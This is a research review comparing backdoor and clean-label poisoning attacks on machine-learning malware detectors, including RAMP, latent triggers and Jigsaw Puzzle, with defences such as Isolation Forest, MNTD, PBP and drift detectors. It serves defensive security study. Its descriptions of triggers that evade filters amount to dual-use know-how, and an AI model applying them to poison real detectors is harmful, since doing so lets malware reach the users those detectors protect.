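| Random bytes | MalConv | 10% | 30.5% | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| Random bytes | MalConvGCG | 1% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Random bytes | MalConvGCG | 10% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 37.6% |
| Fixed trigger of Zhan and colleagues | MalConv | 1% | 9.8% | 96.2% | 89.4% |
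| Fixed trigger of Zhan and colleagues | MalConvGCG | 1% | 64.6% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| MalPDT | MalConv | 1% | 2.9% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| MalPDT | MalConvGCG | 1% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 82.0% |

The paper's main claim is that RAMP achieves more than 90% on MalConv at 1% poisoning, but the rows for random bytes, which are averages over five runs, show 73% and 65%, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. On MalConvGCG at the same rate, the gain of four points is much smaller than the variation between runs. The rows for the other two attacks have no standard deviations and may come from single runs. One pair of results, 1.8% and 82.0%, comes from experiments that differ only in where the extra bytes went, which is a reason to be cautious about individual figures.

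However, the improvement on MalConv is too large and too consistent to be chance. It is also hard to explain as plain evasion, because malware with the same random trigger rarely got past a model whose poisoned files had no RAMP bytes. Evasion may account for more of the 64.6% that Zhan and colleagues' trigger achieved alone on MalConvGCG. That trigger came from a search for one that pushes files towards a benign classification, and Xin and colleagues do not report how often it fools a model updated with clean data.

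Both older attacks became much stronger with more poison. At a 10% poisoning rate, the fixed trigger alone hid 68% of malware from MalConv and 93% from MalConvGCG, while MalPDT hid 71% and 68% respectively. MalPDT did poorly at 1%, but that comparison may be slightly unfair, because Xin and colleagues tested it with correct labels even though their review of earlier work lists it among the attacks that change labels.

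Whether MalConv or MalConvGCG resists backdoors better depends on the trigger. MalConvGCG has been described as more robust. The suggested reason is that its gating mechanism, which adjusts the filters' responses using information from the whole file, suppresses misleading local patterns. The results for random bytes fit this view, but Zhan and colleagues' fixed trigger worked far better on MalConvGCG than on MalConv.

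### Checks on the poisoned files

Xin and colleagues checked 1,000 poisoned files from each version of RAMP with a parser for the Windows file format, and all of them passed. They considered it unnecessary to run any of the files because their changes should not affect what a program does. Checking the format is the weakest of the usual tests of whether a program works. They also checked only benign files. The malware has to work too, although the attacker changes it less because it needs only the trigger.

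Their evidence on labels is better than in the earlier backdoor experiments, which used one or two antivirus products or none. They submitted 100 poisoned files from each version to VirusTotal. An average of about 0.5 scanners flagged each file, and only 1% of the files were flagged by five or more. Yet the detector under attack gave these files an average score of about 0.85, where 1 means certainly malicious. One network can therefore classify a benign program as malware while nearly all other scanners label it clean, as both RAMP and the latent-trigger attack require.

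The result depends on how the attacker makes the changes. When the researchers started from content copied from malware, the detector's average score was almost the same, but at least five scanners flagged 97% of the files. Although the researchers labelled these files benign, this version also failed as a backdoor, probably because the poisoned files shared malicious content as well as the trigger, and the network could learn from either.

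EMBER2024 applies the five-scanner threshold to malicious files, but its benign files must have no detections. An average of 0.52 detections over 100 files is 52 in total. If one file had five detections and the other 47 were in separate files, 48 files would fail the benign rule. The detections could also be concentrated in very few files, and the average isn't enough to tell which happened. A dataset with these rules would exclude files with one to four detections, so the attacker would have to make more files.

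### Results against defences

Three general-purpose defences did little against RAMP. STRIP flags files whose verdict hardly changes when the defender mixes in other content, on the assumption that a trigger will dominate its surroundings. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean files, it missed every triggered file. D'Onghia and colleagues had already found that STRIP only partly separated their latent-trigger files from clean ones. They also tested MNTD, which trains a second model to recognise backdoored networks, and found it not significantly better than guessing.

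Fine-Pruning removes filters that clean files rarely activate and then retrains the network on clean data. It reduced RAMP's success rate from 95% to 89% on MalConv and from 22% to 15% on MalConvGCG. The MalConv backdoor mostly survived, whereas retraining on clean files had been enough to remove the fixed-trigger backdoors of 2023. However, the attack had worked much better than average on the MalConv model tested, and a typical one might be easier to repair.

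Anti-Backdoor Learning is meant to isolate poisoned files by finding those that a network learns unusually easily. It found none of the 320 poisoned files on MalConv and 8 of 320 on MalConvGCG. It also reduced the detectors' accuracy to 56% and 50%, respectively, on a test set where guessing would score 50%. The fall in attack success to 0% on MalConvGCG is therefore not evidence that the backdoor was removed, because a network that labelled every file malicious would give the same result.

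### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

The negative result of 2023 and the positive results of 2026 involve different attackers, so they don't contradict each other. The table lists clean-label attacks on MalConv.

| Attack | What the attacker learns from the detector | Benign files | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, D’Onghia and colleagues | nothing | ordinary | 2,000 random bytes | 30% | 8.5% |
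| Fixed trigger, Xin and colleagues | nothing | ordinary | 96 random bytes | 1% | 5.5% |
| RAMP | scores | altered to resemble malware | 96 random bytes | 1% | 65 to 73% |
| Latent trigger, D’Onghia and colleagues | structure and weights | wrongly flagged as malware | filter responses | 0.1% | 100% |

The two studies broadly agree that the simplest attack, a random string of bytes in ordinary benign programs, is a weak backdoor. Their results differ somewhat at higher poisoning rates, where Xin and colleagues reached 30.5% with 10% poisoning and the earlier study never exceeded 8.5%. The studies used different data, starting networks and trigger positions, any of which might explain the gap.

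Fine-tuning cannot explain why RAMP succeeded, because the failed 2023 attack also targeted a network during fine-tuning. Neither study tested a new network trained from scratch on all of a company's files, so it is unknown whether these attacks would work in that case. Fine-tuning reduces the number of files an attacker needs. One per cent of EMBER's training set is 6,000 files, while one per cent of the update in the RAMP experiment is 320. If a company updates its detector on small batches of new files, an attacker may need to poison only a small share of one batch, which weakens the objection that a real training set is too large to poison.

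The best-controlled evidence concerns the choice of benign files. When Xin and colleagues kept the trigger, network and poisoning rate the same but made the benign files resemble malware, the attack's success rate rose from 5.5% to between 65% and 73%. Adding random bytes without using the detector's scores made no clear difference, so the increase came from how the detector scored the files rather than from the amount of added material.

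A better trigger can also be enough. The latent trigger reached 100% even without wrongly flagged files, and Zhan and colleagues' trigger reached 65% on MalConvGCG with ordinary benign programs. The attackers who succeeded at low poisoning rates had all used information from a detector. The 2023 finding therefore still holds for an outsider who can submit files but cannot examine or query the model. It does not show that raw-byte detectors resist clean-label backdoors in general.

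### Blanking everything except code

All the triggers above occupy bytes that the program does not need, which suggests a simple defence. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019) sketched a tool that zeroes out every program section that contains no code. According to D'Onghia and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy on either benign or malicious files. A detector that uses this method does not process any bytes hidden in the sections without code.

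D'Onghia and colleagues concede that blanking would defeat their own attacks and any other backdoor that does not alter executable code, but they say it would also damage the detector. A network trained on blanked files can learn only from code and misses useful evidence elsewhere in the program. The problem is worse for packed malware, because its real code is compressed or encrypted and may be kept in unusual sections. They argue that the original test found no loss of accuracy because its programs were mostly unpacked.

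The objection is supported by a measurement, though on favourable data, whereas the reply is an argument offered without a test. An experiment with a realistic share of packed programs would measure how much blanking lowers accuracy. That loss matters to a company even if it never suffers a backdoor attack, since packing is common and blanking would affect the detector every day.

Xin and colleagues did not test blanking against RAMP. Their default trigger is in the file's header, which is not a section, so a tool that followed the original proposal exactly would leave the trigger in place. A defender could also overwrite the unused header bytes without risk to the program, although the detector might lose some evidence there too.

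An attacker could respond by putting the trigger in the code, as D'Onghia and colleagues plan to try. This is plausible, since Lucas and colleagues' evasion attack already modifies executable bytes while keeping programs working. But the attacker would have to change instructions in every poisoned file and in the malware without changing what the programs do. That would remove much of the freedom that made raw-byte detectors an easier target for working triggers.

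## Whether filters and inspections find realistic triggers

A company can blank unused bytes without knowing whether they contain a trigger, but most defences for feature-based classifiers have to find either the poisoned files before training or signs of a backdoor in the finished model. Realistic triggers might make this easier, because an attacker limited to 17 Windows features has few places to put a trigger and may need unusual values to get a strong effect. Copying code from benign apps, as in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, reduces this disadvantage by making many more features available.

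### Filtering the training files

Severi and colleagues tested three filters against their attacks that used 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and flags files that end up alone after only a few splits. The spectral-signature filter finds the direction in which the benign files vary most and removes the 15% that stand out most along it. The clustering filter groups similar files and removes each file with a probability that depends on how tight its group is, because files with the same trigger should form a tight group.

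The table shows how many poisoned files, and how many of EMBER's 300,000 benign training files, each filter removed.

| Model | Trigger values | Isolation Forest, poisoned / benign | Clustering, poisoned / benign | Spectral signatures, poisoned / benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM trees | Rare values | 6,000 / 11,184 | 3,825 / 102,251 | 962 / 45,000 |
| LightGBM trees | Values with little influence on the clean model | 6,000 / 11,480 | 3,372 / 93,430 | 961 / 44,999 |
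| LightGBM trees | Greedy choice of values that occur together | 204 / 8,927 | 1,607 / 115,282 | 328 / 45,000 |
| Neural network | Rare values | 6,000 / 14,512 | 3,075 / 137,597 | 906 / 45,000 |
| Neural network | Values with little influence on the clean model | 6,000 / 15,362 | 2,499 / 125,460 | 906 / 45,000 |
| Neural network | Greedy choice of values that occur together | 175 / 13,289 | 1,610 / 120,401 | 904 / 45,000 |

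Isolation Forest found every poisoned file from the two conspicuous strategies, and the retrained models detected at least 99% of triggered malware. Against the greedy strategy, Isolation Forest removed about 3% of the poisoned files and 3 to 4% of the benign files, so it did no better than removing files at random.

The spectral filter failed against every trigger. Removing 15% of the files at random would catch about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned ones, and the filter never caught many more than that. Clustering clearly beat chance only against the conspicuous triggers aimed at the tree model, and in every test it discarded between 31% and 46% of the benign files. Against the trigger built from rare values and aimed at the neural network, clustering removed half the poisoned files and nearly half the benign ones, so the poisoned share of the benign-labelled files hardly changed. The neural network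 then detected 35% of triggered malware, down from 41% with no filter.

The greedy triggers were the hardest to find and, against the tree model, by far the weakest. But a weak trigger is not always hard to find. The neural network detected about 83% of malware carrying the low-influence values, almost the same as for the greedy triggers, yet Isolation Forest found all the poisoned files.

Isolation Forest worked only after Severi and colleagues cut the data down to the 32 most important features. On full vectors it found about 1% of the poisoned Windows files, none of the Android ones and 12.5% of the PDFs. A trigger of 17 features is therefore easy to miss among 2,351, even when its values are rare. The defender has to guess which features matter. Severi and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the attacker will choose important ones, and that the company has a small set of trusted,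 labelled files.

The Windows filters ran on feature vectors. The side effects of editing real programs might make the poisoned files easier to find if they were the same in every file, or harder to find if they varied and spread the poisoned files apart.

### Strong triggers that filters miss

Utomo and colleagues measured poison recall, the share of poisoned files that a filter removes, for eight ways of choosing trigger values. The table gives results for six of them when the attacker poisoned malware-like benign files at a rate of 1%. The success rates are for models trained without the filter.

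| Trigger values | EMBER 2018, attack success | EMBER 2018, poison recall | EMBER2024, attack success | EMBER2024, poison recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Values with little influence on the clean model | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Benign-leaning values within a set frequency range | 95.4% | 90.3% | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
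| Low-influence values that also occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Greedy choice of values that occur together | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

Utomo and colleagues warn that the success rate alone can be misleading, because a filter may remove most of the poisoned files before the model trains on them. The attacks in the first two rows of the table have the highest success rates, but they may be the least dangerous to a company that uses Isolation Forest, since at most a handful of poisoned files would remain.

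The results also suggest that an attacker can stay hidden without giving up most of the attack's strength. Using values at the 95th percentile instead of rare ones lowered the attack's success rate by four to six points, and the filter missed 71% to 94% of the poisoned files. On EMBER2024, using low-influence values that occur together barely reduced the success rate. On the older dataset, the same method reduced it by about 20 points, though its results varied widely between runs.

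The filter's settings favoured the defender. Isolation Forest needs an estimate of how much of the data is anomalous, and the researchers set it to 2%. The poison made up 1% of the training set, or 2% of the benign files, so the estimate was about right, but a real company would not know the poisoning rate.

Two other filters showed the same pattern. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of files with rare or low-influence values, but less than 10% of files with the 95th-percentile or co-occurring low-influence values. The method worked much better against conspicuous triggers here than it did for Severi and colleagues. Some of the improvement may be because Utomo and colleagues put all features on a common scale before filtering.

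The models were not retrained after filtering, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work with the remaining poison. Like the attacks, the filters ran only on feature vectors.

### Using the model's errors to find poison

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a later defence that found even the greedy triggers. The defender ranks the features with a simple decision tree, keeps the top 16 and groups the benign-labelled files by similarity. The defender assumes the largest group is clean, because an attacker wants to submit as few files as possible, and trains a model on this group and all the malware. The defender then measures the model's error on every other group, adds the groups with the lowest error to the training set and repeats the process.

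Poisoned groups should be added last, because the model's error on them stays high. They contain benign files with a trigger that the model has not yet learned to associate with benign software. In the basic version, the defender stops after adding 80% of the groups. A refined version flags groups on which the error falls unusually sharply once the model trains on them.

The defender can then discard the suspicious files or patch them by replacing their most important features with values from files that seem clean. The table shows attack success rates for the refined version on a tenth of EMBER, with a LightGBM model. Each figure is an average of only a few runs.

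| Trigger | Poisoning rate | No defence | Suspicious files discarded | Suspicious files patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous values | 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
| Conspicuous values | 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
| Conspicuous values | 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | not given |
| Greedy choice | 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| Greedy choice | 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |
| Greedy choice | 4% | 49.0% | 1.5% | not given |

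Discarding worked well in every case, including against the greedy triggers that the 2020 filters mostly missed. Patching was unreliable, and against the greedy triggers it left the attack stronger than it was with no defence.

Discarding files also increased false alarms. The defended models wrongly flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of benign files, about half a point more than the patched ones. Anderson and Roth had tested EMBER's original model at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Part of the gap may come from the smaller training set, but a company could hardly release a detector that flags one benign program in 50.

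The defender does not need to know the model's structure or have trusted files, which would require experts to check malware data by hand. The method assumes that poison appears only in benign-labelled files and that the trigger uses important features. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that including some unimportant features in the trigger might keep the poisoned files from forming a recognisable group, though it would probably weaken the attack. They did not test such a trigger. They designed the method for any type of model, but their malware experiments cover only LightGBM on feature vectors.

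### Inspecting a trained model

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) examines the finished model and does not need the poisoned files. The defender trains thousands of small "shadow" models, half clean and half with backdoors that use random triggers. The defender then trains a second classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their outputs on a set of test inputs. In the stronger version, called query tuning, the defender also adjusts the test inputs during training to make the differences clearer.

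*Jigsaw Puzzle* tested MNTD with 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models. It reports AUC, the probability that MNTD gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The figures below are for MNTD with query tuning.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Features MNTD used for its random triggers | AUC |
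|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack of Severi and colleagues, Android | 4% | 309 editable features | 0.862 |
| Greedy attack of Severi and colleagues, Windows | 4% | 35 editable features | 0.919 |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle*, feature vectors | 0.1% | all 10,000 | 0.518 to 0.545 |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle*, code | 0.1% | all 10,000 | 0.514 to 0.524 |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle*, code | 0.1% | the 2,171 with usable code | 0.476 to 0.515 |

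MNTD could detect models with the greedy backdoor, even though Isolation Forest had found hardly any of the poisoned files used to plant it. In the Android test, MNTD needed query tuning to detect these models. Without tuning, it succeeded in only one of five rounds.

The last three rows are the most direct evidence on whether realism helps the defender. Yang and colleagues argue that code triggers are harder to find because they can use so many features. But MNTD's detection was already close to chance against the vector version, so the code version could not evade it much better. Giving the defender the exact list of 2,171 features made no difference, so the size of the search space can't be the only obstacle. That list depends on the attacker's tools and choice of benign apps, and a real defender would not have it.

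The attack's narrow target may also help it avoid detection, but the comparison does not isolate this effect, because the greedy attack also used 40 times as much poison. Nobody ran MNTD on the greedy attack at 0.1% poison, where it hid only a third of Android malware and might have been just as hard to detect.

One result suggests that a backdoor can avoid MNTD without being selective. When the attacker had limited data and the defender used a support vector machine, the code triggers for Mobisec and Tencentprotect hid more than 80% of other malware, yet MNTD still failed to detect the backdoors. *Jigsaw Puzzle* attributes this to a mismatch between the random triggers in the shadow models and the code triggers. However, the paper reports no test of MNTD on an ordinary backdoor in a support vector machine, so MNTD may work poorly on that type of model.

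To use MNTD, a defender needs some clean training data, enough computing power to train thousands of models, and a rough idea of how the attacker builds triggers. The researchers suggest scanning for a backdoor in one malware family at a time, but they did not test this, and their collection has 400 families.

### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

*PBP*, by Nguyen and colleagues, is meant to remove a backdoor whether or not anyone has detected it. The defender starts with a neural network that may be backdoored and a small set of clean files. The defender trains a new network to imitate the suspect network's internal activity and notes which connections change most during training, since these probably carry the backdoor. The defender then adds random noise to the suspect network and retrains it on the clean files, reversing the updates to the suspicious connections in alternate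 rounds.

With clean files equal to 10% of the training data, the method cut the success rate of the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack from 83–100% to 1–13%, depending on the poisoning rate. It cut the success rate of the greedy attack on EMBER from about 99% to 15–18%. Five other ways of retraining the network left that rate at 99% or higher.

The EMBER result is hard to interpret because the trigger also worked on a clean network. Nguyen and colleagues found that a network trained without poison classified almost 90% of the triggered malware as benign. A repair that removed only the backdoor would therefore have left the success rate near 90%, so the other methods' failure on EMBER is weak evidence about whether they removed the backdoor. The fall to about 15% means that the repaired network had become stricter than a clean one.

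Accuracy on clean EMBER files also fell from about 99% to 96.5%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the stricter network classifying benign files as malware. If all the additional errors were false alarms, the repaired network would wrongly flag an additional 5% or so of benign files. On Android, further training recovered much of the lost accuracy and kept the attack's success rate below 9%.

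For *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the clean network misclassified almost none of the triggered malware, so the reduction is good evidence that the repair removed the backdoor. MNTD could not detect this attack, but it was fairly easy to erase. Simpler methods sometimes worked too, though mainly at higher poisoning rates. The repair also worked with only 983 clean apps, about 1% of the training data.

Nguyen and colleagues reproduced *Jigsaw Puzzle* on feature vectors, so they did not test whether the larger triggers that come with real code would be harder to erase. To use their method, the defender needs access to the network's internals and a set of files known to be clean. The method cannot repair a tree model such as EMBER's default classifier.

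### Drift detectors under poisoning

A company may also have a defence that was not designed for backdoors, such as a drift detector, which picks out new files that look unlike the training data so that analysts can check them. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks that had to get past both a neural-network classifier and a drift detector. In most tests, analysts examine the 500 most unusual files from a later month and block any malware they find. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the file stays out of those 500.

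One of the detectors, CADE, compresses each feature vector into a few numbers. It is trained to keep files of the same class close together and to reconstruct the original vector from those numbers. CADE treats a file as suspicious if it lies far from the centre of every class.

Yang, Lie and Papernot found that adding more poison, which usually helps a backdoor, could reduce the attack's overall success once the company had retrained CADE on the poisoned files. Their explanation is that CADE must keep many different poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them, and there is too little room near the benign centre. It therefore moves files with the trigger further out, where they look unusual. A second detector, Transcendent, showed a similar effect when it used the same kind of compression.

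The effect appeared on Windows feature vectors where the attacker could edit only 17 features, so it does not depend on unrealistic triggers. In the Android experiments, the attacker could add any of 16,978 features. In both cases, the researchers edited feature vectors rather than real programs.

The study is better evidence about drift detectors than about backdoors. At the sizes used for poisoning, the triggers also fooled a classifier trained on clean data about 95% to 100% of the time, so the attacker hardly needed poisoning to evade it. The retraining was also artificial, because every file added to the training set was poisoned.

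A company could benefit from this defence without knowing anything about the trigger, but it would need many analysts. The 500 files were 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of its Android apps. In a feed of a million files, analysts would have to examine 80,000 by hand at the 8% rate.
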